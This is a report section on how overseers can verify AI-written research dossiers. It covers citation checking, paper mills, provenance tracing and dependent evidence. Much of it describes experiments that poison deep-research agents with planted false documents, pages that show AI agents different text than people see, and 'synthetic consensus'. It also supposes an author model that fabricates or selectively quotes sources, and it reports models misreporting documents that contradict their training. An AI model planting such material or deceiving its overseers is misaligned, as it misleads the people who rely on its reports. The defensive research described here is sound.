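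A dossier may be harder to check than this average suggests. ExpertQA, one of the 11 collections, is more like a dossier than most of the others because it consists of sourced answers to experts' questions. GauntletScore and the six leading single models all had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on it. With the error rates it had on ExpertQA, GauntletScore would catch 12 of the 20 bad citations and flag about 40 sound ones. Only 23% of its flags would be right, hardly better than the 17% the committee would get by picking citations at random.

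Checkers tend to miss a single wrong detail in a text that is otherwise right. In one collection of full-length news articles paired with multi-sentence summaries, 57 summaries were unsupported. One of GauntletScore's component models, working alone, caught only 21 of them. GauntletScore caught 33, largely because it read the summaries one sentence at a time. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2024 that most of a checker's errors on another benchmark involved nuanced information it had failed to process.

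Dropped hedges are one case of this problem. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studied how AI systems rewrite conversations into stored memories. In one example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" became a flat statement that Alice had received administrator status on a particular date. Kwon's tool compares the rewrite with the original, using lists of words that signal negation, conditions, doubt or hearsay. On texts not used to build them, the lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions such as "officials said". English has far more ways to express doubt than negation, so no list of hedges is complete. A language model that looked for hedges and attributions one sentence at a time found 15 to 17 percentage points more of them.

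Kwon also asked language models whether each rewrite would mislead a later reader. Out of 20 misleading rewrites, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10, and the word lists caught 19. The models' explanations often mentioned that the rewrite had kept the "core fact". On rewrites with deliberately unusual phrasing, however, Haiku caught 92% and the lists caught 58%. Both sets were small, but the results suggest using the two methods together, because a model can handle unfamiliar wording and a list can catch a missing "may" even when the sentence seems right.

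Checking whether a claim has dropped its source's hedges can supplement, but not replace, a full check that the source supports the claim. Of 29 bad memories that an AI system extracted from business emails, 27 contained invented or inferred claims and only 2 had lost a hedge or condition. Such losses were much more common in conversations written to contain hearsay, where they accounted for 11 of 20 bad memories.

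Models may also misreport a source because it contradicts their training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models official-sounding documents that did so, and Claude Sonnet failed to report roughly one in three of them as written. An AI assembling a dossier could therefore misreport the very sources that contradict the expected answer. A checker that runs on a similar model might miss these errors for the same reason, although the experiment did not test this.

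### Linking each claim to a passage

Much of this work would be easier if the dossier showed which passage each claim relies on. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents record this while they write, in a network that connects each claim to the reasoning behind it and to excerpts from its sources. Each connection would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", so that readers could still see sources that contradict the claim.

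They suggest four measures for such a system: the share of claims a reader can trace to a source, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources the report discloses, and the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Their basic requirement is that verifying a report should take far less effort than producing it.

The simplest link between a claim and its source is an exact quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that answered a question and then quoted a passage from a web page as evidence. After initial training, the model copied passages perfectly about 75% of the time, so the software restricted its quotations to text that appeared in the source. Human raters judged the answers both plausible and supported by the quotation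 for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest.

Most current models can quote accurately without such restrictions, but their quotations often don't cover the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of four American clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and asked for an exact quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims. An AI judge that saw only the claim and its quotations found that the quotations fully supported 37.1% of the claims and partly supported nearly all the others. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% fully supported, and GPT-4.1 mini did worst, with 13.2%.

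Most of the missing support was in the guidelines. When software searched for better quotations in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So a claim with an insufficient quotation is often sound, and a second search is worth trying before rejecting it.

Exact quotations make citations faster to check. A text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, without relying on the judgment of a person or a model, and the reader doesn't have to hunt through a long document for the relevant passage. If this cut the time per citation from ten minutes to three, for example, the committee could check all 120 citations in 6 hours instead of 20.

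The time and expense are harder to estimate. The agent has to store a network of excerpts and connections and check it while writing. Critics of the proposal expect this to be slow and expensive, and argue that ordinary activity logs are enough. Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs record what an agent did but not which passage supports which claim, and that checking everything by hand afterwards can take more work than writing the report did. Their evidence that such networks are practical comes mainly from agents that use them as memory, not from audits of finished reports.

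A link also takes the reader to the passage that the author model chose. In the migraine example, the quotation was exact, but the condition appeared just outside it. This can happen by accident. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the extracts in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent had lost needed context. A deceptive author model could do it on purpose, so the overseer should always read the text around the quotation, at least for decisive claims.

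### What a support check takes for granted

Even a perfect support check does not test whether the source itself is true. GopherCite had this weakness because it treated whatever pages Google Search returned as reliable. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". The system could pick misleading evidence even from reputable sources.

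## How false sources enter a dossier and change its conclusion

A false source can change a dossier's conclusion only if someone publishes it, the research agent finds it, and the agent accepts it as true. Evidence on the first step comes mostly from studies of scientific fraud. Researchers have studied the other two steps by inserting false documents into agents' search results and counting how many reports adopted the false claims.

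### Papers for sale

The best-documented suppliers of false sources are paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, mostly to researchers who need publications for their careers. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, written by members of a working group on the problem, explains that customers can buy a whole manuscript or just a place in the author list, and that some mills also sell citations to their papers. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the number of such agencies at more than 1,000.

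Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, compiled 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from experts' lists. The number of suspected articles has doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all scientific publications. At those rates, there would be 16 times as many suspected articles after six years, but only about a third more publications overall. Some of the apparent growth may come from people looking harder for fraud, because the lists include only what somebody noticed. However, most experts believe that the great majority of paper-mill articles remain undetected.

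Nobody knows what share of the literature these articles make up. *A call for research* cites estimates that mills produced 2% to 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, an article on co-authorship, puts their share of published biomedical work at 3% to 15%.

Publication in a journal offers limited protection, since some editors help the fraud along. The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors with unusually many problem papers. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 30.2% of the papers it later retracted. They also followed ARDA, a business that offers guaranteed publication in a list of journals. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a large index of scientific journals, dropped some of these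 journals, ARDA replaced them with others.

An overseer cannot rely on retractions either. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, so the studies could not have happened as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. Retraction rates also differ between neighbouring fields, from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for papers on microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and cancer. An unretracted paper therefore deserves more suspicion in some fields than in others.

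A paper mill has little reason to care which migraine drug a hospital buys, so most of its papers would distort a dossier's conclusion only by accident. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews published between 2013 and 2024 directly cited a retracted paper-mill article. That figure is reassuring, but it excludes citations of paper-mill articles that have not been retracted. Fabrication is also getting easier. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account, describes mills that now use AI to write their articles and open datasets to make up results, so the tests for fabricated data discussed later in this report are more important.

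### Pages written for AI systems

Companies already write web pages to influence what chatbots recommend, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. Much of this material may be accurate, if one-sided. But Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, report that several online communities, including one that discusses medical supplements, found malicious posts meant to manipulate AI answers and changed their moderation in response. The press has also reported AI agents covertly posting on Reddit and editing Wikipedia.

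False pages can survive for a long time even on a site with many volunteer editors. One contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history over more than a decade before she was exposed in 2022. Cases like this show that people plant false material and that some of it lasts, but how often it ends up in a dossier is unknown.

### Sources the author model could write itself

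An author model steering a dossier toward a particular conclusion could fabricate the evidence for it. So could an ally, such as another agent or a company that stands to gain. For now this is only a possibility. Luo and colleagues' list of attackers includes people who publish pages, edit other people's pages or control search services, but not the agent itself.

A language model could easily write the false documents, since one wrote all of those used in the experiment described next. Getting the agent's search tool to return them would be harder, because the model would need permission to post on the web and a search engine would have to index the page in time. A shared folder of background documents would be an easier target, because the model would only have to save a file there. An overseer can make both routes harder by giving the agent read-only tools and being wary of any source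 that first appeared after the committee commissioned the dossier.

### An experiment with 5,933 false documents

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find and believe false sources in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They paired each of 100 research tasks from DeepResearch Bench with a conclusion that they had confirmed was false by checking authoritative records. One task asked how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst when they do not know which way the molecule is facing. Its false conclusion was that Gaussian 23, a chemistry program, has a new command that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it.

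Their program, MisKnow-Agent, then had a language model write research papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts supporting each false conclusion. Each document was attributed to an invented institution with high, medium or low authority. With five institutions at each level, this made 60 documents per task. Five models with web search then judged every document, and MisKnow-Agent revised any that at least one model did not judge false. After this filter and a manual screening for quality, 5,933 documents remained.

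Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without putting any of them online or removing the genuine results. Each agent ran on three models, which gave six configurations. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. An AI judge classified the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

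No report reached the false conclusion without false documents, but with one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports did across the six configurations. The table gives the averages for each factor the experiment varied.

| Factor | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Number of false documents | None 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
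| Form | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Claimed authority | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Time of arrival | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

Except in the first row, each test allowed up to three false documents. Unless otherwise noted in the row, they looked like research papers from highly authoritative institutions.

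### What made the agents believe

The form of a document mattered more than the institution behind it. Changing a social media post into a paper raised adoption by 23.5 percentage points, and papers were the most persuasive form in all six configurations. Changing the institution from low to high authority raised adoption by 14.8 points. Both results make an overseer's job harder, because a forger can imitate the layout of a paper or invent a prestigious institute with almost no effort.

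Late arrival had the largest effect. When a false document turned up early, the agent kept searching and could still find something that contradicted or displaced it. This could not happen when the document arrived after the last search. WebThinker seemed much more resistant than DeerFlow when the documents arrived in the first search (27.7% adoption against 53.3%), but its advantage disappeared when they arrived just before writing (87.7% against 83.3%). Its earlier resistance therefore probably came from the research that followed rather than an ability to reject false evidence. If the migraine dossier's decisive trial first appears in the agent's final search, the committee has good reason to check that trial first, though it would need a reliable search history to know when the trial appeared.

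Adding more documents after the first had little effect. The average rose by about six points between one and three documents, then fell slightly. An overseer who looks only for suspicious clusters of agreeing sources would therefore miss a single false document, which has the most effect for the least fabrication.

These averages combine the chance that an agent finds a false document with the chance that it then believes it. Zhu and colleagues separated the two:

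share of reports that adopt the falsehood = share of runs that find a false document × share of those runs that believe it

WebThinker running on the model Intern-S1-Pro found a false document in 72.0% of its runs and accepted it in 76.4% of those, so it adopted 55.0% of the false conclusions. Running on Qwen3.5-397B, it found one in 98.0% of runs but accepted it in only 51.0% of those, so it adopted 50.0%. The totals are similar because the Intern-S1-Pro configuration, which accepted false documents more often, happened to find fewer of them. It would lose that advantage if the false documents ranked high in its search results.

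A more capable model did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three models on a general ability index but also had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker, at 60%. The experiment provides no evidence on whether the stronger models released since then do better.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its normal search on. Gemini adopted 27% of the false conclusions with one document and 54% with three, a much larger increase than in the open-source agents. Source authority also had a larger effect, with adoption at 54% for high-authority sources and 8% for low-authority ones. Papers were again the most effective format (54%) and social media posts the least (28%). Gemini may treat a file supplied by the user as more trustworthy than a web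 page it finds, which would make these figures too high for ordinary use.

### Models that recognised the falsehood adopted it anyway

The three models behind the open-source agents were among the five that had checked the documents, so each had called all 5,933 false when asked directly about each one. During a long research task, the same models based their reports on these documents.

MisKnow-Agent kept only documents that all five models had rejected in the direct check, so their 100% score there was guaranteed. It doesn't show that these models would spot every false source. But the filter does rule out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the models couldn't tell the documents were false.

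Two differences probably explain the gap. First, the model's only task in the direct check was to decide whether one document was true. During research, its task was to answer a question, and a relevant document with a clear answer looked like progress. An agent may also condense a document into notes early on and later reuse them without returning to the source. Zhu and colleagues found this in some of WebThinker's records, where false evidence from an early search resurfaced in the final writing. Second, the verifiers could search the ordinary web, which contained none of the false documents, while the research agents searched a collection that included them.

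This suggests an easy extra test for the hospital committee. For each decisive claim, the committee can take the source out of the dossier and ask a model, in a fresh session with web search, whether the trial and its results are real. A good answer from the author model while it was writing the report can't replace this test, because the same models failed at that stage.

### Two defences and their limits

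The first defence added an instruction to the user's question before the research began. The agent was to treat everything it found as unverified, base important claims on primary sources or on independent reliable ones, and qualify or leave out anything with weak support. In the second defence, another agent running on the same model revised the finished report. It picked out the important claims, searched for evidence on each, kept those it judged supported, corrected those it judged contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

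Zhu and colleagues tried both on DeerFlow with its three models. The ranges run from the best model to the worst.

| Defence | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Second agent after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Every defence helped every model, but none solved the problem. Combining the instruction with the second agent worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination worked less well than either defence alone. The adoption rate was 62% with both, 57% with only the instruction and 58% with only the second agent.

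The second agent could fail because it searched the same polluted collection as the first. Suppose somebody has planted two papers about an invented trial of the new migraine drug, and the dossier cites one of them for the claim that the drug prevents two more attacks a month. When the second agent extracts this claim and searches for evidence on it, the planted papers are likely to match closely, because the claim came from one of them. The agent then finds the paper that misled the author model, or the other one, and marks the claim as supported. It might also treat the second paper as independent confirmation, a mistake that a later section discusses in detail.

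A second opinion is worth most when it draws on different evidence. The committee could have the second agent look for the trial in a public registry or a regulator's files, and bar it from using anything the dossier already cites. Using a different model as well would guard against shared biases, but that model can still find the same false papers if it searches the same collection. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence throughout the research, each time it enters the agent's notes, and again when the agent writes its conclusions.

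### How a citation lends credit to a false source

A false source gains credibility each time someone cites it. For example, Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and filled the fake preprints about it with warnings. She told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed article still cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She thinks this made language models treat the condition as more real, because a journal now mentioned it by name, but her view is not based on a controlled test.

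The journal article also left out the warnings. A committee that opened one of the preprints would have seen within a minute that it was a joke, but in the journal article it would have found an ordinary sentence with an ordinary reference. A dossier that cited the article would have passed a support check, and the committee would have found the problem only by following the article's reference back to the preprint.

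A claim that begins on an obscure blog and then appears in a journal gains a paper-like form and a respected publisher. Zhu and colleagues found that both features made their agents more credulous, which suggests that the move could make the claim much more convincing to an AI. For Gemini, authority alone made the difference between 8% and 54%.

A dossier can make a false source seem credible in the same way. If the hospital publishes its migraine dossier, the next agent to research the drug may find a hospital report that appears to confirm the invented trial. Some paper mills also sell citations to their own articles. A source's citation count is therefore poor evidence that it is genuine.

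### From simulated search to the open web

Other experiments confirm that manipulated web content can mislead AI systems, though success rates vary widely. In *DRNOISE* (2026), one false document lowered the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points, even though they could still have worked out the right answer from other records. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that a short addition to a page anyone can edit sometimes led research agents to recommend products that do not exist. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of manipulation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and was higher when several distinct sources agreed. Luo and colleagues found that false content can also influence how an agent compares options, and that this changed the top recommendation in 16% to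 28% of reports.

All of these experiments simulated at least part of the search, because a realistic test would mean publishing falsehoods where people could find them. For the same reason, none of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey tested a commercial research product from start to finish with false pages on the live web. The bixonimania preprints were a live test of a kind, but we can't estimate a rate from a single case.

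The simulations probably exaggerate how often agents find false documents. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, DeerFlow found at least one in 94% to 97% of its runs. On the open web, a false page competes with other pages on the topic, moderators may delete it, and a search engine may take weeks to list it or never list it. Zhang and colleagues identify getting the agent to find the false page as the bottleneck in their experiments, which did not test the effect of moderation or indexing delays. The risk also depends on the product. When Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to two commercial agents, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

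Other features of the simulations make them too optimistic. MisKnow-Agent kept only documents that all five of its models recognised as false, which excluded the ones that would be most dangerous in practice. A fabricated trial of a new drug might contradict nothing on record, so a model that searched for a refutation would find none. The invented institutions in the simulations also had no history, whereas a paper-mill article can appear in a real journal with a real identifier. Someone who wanted to mislead the hospital could also choose a subject with few genuine sources, where a false one would have little competition.

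The 54.7% figure is therefore an estimate of how often certain agents adopt a falsehood when a document supporting it is already in the collection they search, not the chance that a given dossier is wrong. For example, if the committee thought there was a 10% chance that the collection contained such a document about the decisive migraine trial, the chance of a false conclusion from this cause would be about 5%.

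## Tracing sources to their origin and testing their independence

A manufactured source can pass both an existence check and a support check, so the overseer also has to trace where it came from. This may take an hour or more per source, so a committee would normally reserve it for decisive claims. Tracing also shows whether several sources share a single origin.

### A provenance check in four steps

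Suppose a trial report is the basis for the claim that the new migraine drug prevents more attacks than the hospital's current one, and nobody on the committee has heard of the research institute the report came from.

The committee first finds out who published the report, using records the institute doesn't control. It can look up who registered the website, whether the institute appears in a company or charity register, and whether its researchers have published elsewhere. It should also open the page from its own computer, because a website can show AI agents different text than it shows people. Luo and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions.

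Next, the committee finds out when the report first appeared, because a report newer than the request for the dossier is suspect. A capture in the Wayback Machine shows that the page existed by a certain day, and a trial registry records when the researchers registered the trial. A forger can change the printed date on a page but can't easily insert an old capture into an archive that somebody else runs. The page may be older than its first capture, since archives miss many pages. Its text may also have changed since then, so the committee should compare the earliest capture with the current version.

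The third step is to ask the people and institutions named in the report to confirm it, using contact details that the author model did not supply. If the report names a hospital where patients took the drug, the committee should get the hospital's number from a public directory, since somebody who invents a trial can also invent an email address for its lead investigator. A researcher who bought a place on a paper-mill article will gladly confirm being its author, so it is better to ask the ethics committee that approved the trial, which keeps its own records and has less reason to lie.

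Finally, the committee finds out where the report's own evidence comes from. A review article should lead to trials, and a trial report should lead to a registration, an ethics approval and patient records. If the committee finds only another summary, it has not yet reached the original evidence.

These steps are much better at catching invented institutions and recently planted pages than at catching fraud by real researchers. An institute with a long history can register a trial on time, treat real patients and then alter the results. The committee would have little chance of noticing without the individual patient data.

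### What signed records prove

Some files carry a signed record of their history. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which calls these records Content Credentials. They work for documents as well as images, video and audio.

When somebody creates or edits a file, the software records details such as the time and the tools used. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the record with a secret key. The reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trusted time-stamps also let the software check that the signer's credentials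 were valid at the time of signing.

A valid credential does not show that the content is true, as C2PA states explicitly. A hospital could validly sign a fabricated trial report. The signer may also be a camera or a program, because the core standard does not cover the identity of people and organisations. Covering that requires an extension. Credentials are optional and easy to remove, so a missing one is very weak evidence of forgery.

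A valid signature can even be wrong about where a file came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and did not break the cryptography. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

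Signatures are still useful when an overseer already trusts the institution that signs. If a drug regulator signed its assessment reports, the committee could accept a copy from the author model without downloading the original, because any alteration would invalidate the signature. The committee would then only have to decide whether to believe the regulator.

### How auditors confirm a bank balance

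Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the company they audit supplies most of the documents. For important items, they ask an outside party, such as a bank, to confirm the figures. This works only if the request reaches the bank and the reply really comes from it.

In *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the Italian dairy company Parmalat had claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities in a Bank of America account in New York. The account was supposedly in the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, certified its 2002 financial statements based on a letter confirming the balance, but the letter was forged and the account did not exist.

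American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes the letter, which was on the bank's stationery and listed three accounts. The employee whose signature was on it denied signing it, and the bank said it had never received a request. The auditor, Grant Thornton, had reportedly prepared a request, but it was unclear whether the firm mailed it or let the Parmalat unit do so. The fraud came to light in December 2003, after the auditor wrote to the bank again. The bank replied that it had no current account relationship with Bonlat and that the earlier letter was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*.

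The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies in the US, covers confirmations in *AS 2310*, in force for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Most of the standard's rules have an obvious counterpart in checking a dossier.

| Rule for auditors | What the hospital committee could do |
|---|---|
| Choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies directly | Choose the claims, find the contact details and write the emails itself |
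| Consider whether the other party has a reason to mislead | Ask the trial hospital or a regulator as well as the drug's manufacturer |
| Consider a blank form, on which the other party fills in the figure | Ask what the trial found, without quoting the dossier's figure |
| Treat a reply from a different address, or one without a signature, as a sign of tampering | Do the same |
| Treat silence, or a purely spoken answer, as no reply, and look for other evidence | Follow up a phone call in writing, or consult the registry |

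Blank forms provide better evidence because nobody can complete them just by agreeing, although fewer people return them. The rules also bar an auditor from sending requests through an intermediary if the company could override that intermediary's safeguards against tampering. By the same reasoning, the committee should not let the author model send the emails, even if it has an email tool and offers to do so.

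The PCAOB's new standard introduced a requirement that, for cash held by third parties, auditors must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at the third party's records, for example on a bank's secure website. Looking at the records is often easier when checking a dossier too, since anyone can read a public trial registry without waiting for a reply. Neither method helps if the third party is part of the fraud.

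### How citations turned a weak claim into a fact

Genuine publications can also mislead collectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce and are injured by β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 articles had stated this as likely or as fact.

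Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the belief and recorded which papers each one cited in support of it. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations. Four papers had experimental data that supported the belief, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. Greenberg found three kinds of distortion.

The first was citation bias, the systematic neglect of contrary evidence. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical papers received the rest. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy.

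The second was amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next. If 20 new papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they add 80 paths to those experiments without any new experiment being done. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Of all the paths, 95% passed through four reviews by one research group.

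The third was invention, in which citation creates the supposed fact. One paper had suggested that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that did not address it. Some papers also cited findings as support for the opposite of what those findings suggested. In one study, three of five patients had none of the protein and the other two had it in only a few fibres. Three papers treated this study as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

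A support check would catch most inventions, but it can't detect bias or amplification, because each citation may be accurate. Greenberg also simulated a literature in which authors who made the claim also cited the evidence critical of it. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, according to an algorithm similar to those search engines use to rank pages.

Greenberg tested how the belief had spread, not whether it was true. The study covered a single belief from Greenberg's own field, so it doesn't show how common such networks are. An AI agent that builds a dossier from the most-cited reviews would inherit the same distortions, and it could cite 20 papers accurately while still relying on evidence from one laboratory.

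### Drawing the citation graph of a dossier

An overseer can apply Greenberg's method to one decisive claim at a time:

1. List the sources that the dossier cites for the claim.
2. In each source, find the sentence that makes the claim, and draw an arrow to whatever that sentence cites. Ignore the rest of the reference list.
3. Repeat this for each new source until the trail reaches original data or stops without any.
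4. Merge endpoints that share an origin, such as two papers about the same patients or two websites with the same owner.
5. Count the endpoints that remain, and look for any document that all the paths pass through.

Suppose the migraine dossier cites a treatment guideline, a review article and a news story for its claim that the drug prevents two more attacks a month than placebo. The trails might look like this:

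- guideline → review article → trial report
- review article → trial report
- news story → manufacturer's press release → trial report

The three citations lead to one trial, so the committee should focus on checking that trial's report. If the report is false, the claim is unsupported.

Merging needs care because researchers often publish several papers about one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that, under the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, reviewers should link such papers and keep the useful information from each. The tool Aggregator uses PubMed records to group papers that probably describe the same registered trial. But AI systems that check medical claims may still give several papers from one trial too much weight, even if they can recognise the connection when asked.

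Software can do some of this work. In Greenberg's study, algorithms identified the most influential papers once the network existed, but a person had to read the papers to see which contained relevant data and which citations misrepresented their sources. *Micropublications* proposes a standard format for recording claims and their support, so that a reader could trace a claim to its data and methods without building each network from scratch. According to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Rahadi (2026) proposes estimating the graph automatically and giving less weight to groups of copies.

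The graph includes only the connections that authors acknowledge. A journalist may rewrite a press release without citing it, and a forger can publish several pages that agree but never mention each other, a tactic that Chen and colleagues call synthetic consensus. The number of endpoints is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent sources. Identical figures, shared mistakes or odd phrases, links between publishers, and dates of first appearance can reveal some hidden copying. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with research agents, labelling pages by origin cut an attack's success rate from 20% to 15% without reducing quality, but an attacker who planted a second site largely defeated the labelling.

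### What dependent sources are worth

Probability theory shows how much a hidden common origin matters. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose a source is four times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. One such source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Five independent ones multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, but five copies of one source still multiply them by only 4. If the committee starts with a 10% probability that the claim is true (odds of 1 to 9), five independent sources raise it to 99%, while five copies raise it to 31%.

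The multiplication assumes that an error in one source doesn't make errors in the others more likely, whether the claim is true or false. The calculation for copies assumes that people would have copied the source whether or not it was right. If editors had checked the source before reprinting it, their decision to reprint it would also be some evidence.

Many sources fall between these extremes, such as two analyses of the same patients. For numerical estimates, like the size of a drug's effect, there is a standard formula. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, the sources are worth

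k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. However many sources there are, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, which in this case is 2.

The same limit applies to asking several AI agents to read one document. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) defines a report as adding no evidence if it provides no further information about the question given the reports already in hand. Repeated readings of a document usually add a little, because one may correct mistakes in another. But in that study, a language model's errors in extracting information from the same document had a correlation of about 0.72, so no number of readings would reduce these errors more than about 1.4 independent readings would. Repeated readings also don't correct errors in the document itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally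 that agents with a shared model family, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports are equivalent to a set of reports from one source on a yes-or-no claim. In their puzzles, each source issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. When all three agreed, they were equivalent to 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and 1 if the reports were copies.

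They then told four AI models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when the reports were independent. In those cases, their probabilities were typically off by about 20 percentage points. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. An overseer should therefore find out how sources are related before discounting them.

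Without such an instruction, some models give copies far too much weight. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Phi-4 judged false news reports about invented people to be true 33% of the time when it saw one report and 96% of the time with three copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11% with one report to 59% with three copies, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. A committee that asks a model how well the evidence supports a claim should first remove duplicates, including reworded ones.

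### When somebody may have forged the whole set

Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest sources if their authors worked separately, but one forger can produce any number of documents that appear unconnected. Let f be the probability that, if the claim is false, a forger would have produced the whole set. The evidence then has a probability of at least f if the claim is false. Its probability if the claim is true can't exceed 1. So the set can multiply the odds by at most

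1 / f.

If f is 5%, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, whether the dossier contains five documents or five hundred. A committee that starts at 10% confidence can't get above 69% from these documents alone, whereas five independent sources seemed to justify 99%.

The real figure is usually well below the limit. Suppose an honest source supports a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Five independent honest sources would all support a true claim with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and a false one with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, a ratio of 1,024. Now add a 5% chance that a forger produced all five documents if the claim is false, and assume that nobody forges evidence for true claims. The probability that all five support a false claim rises to about 0.05, and the ratio falls to about 6.5.

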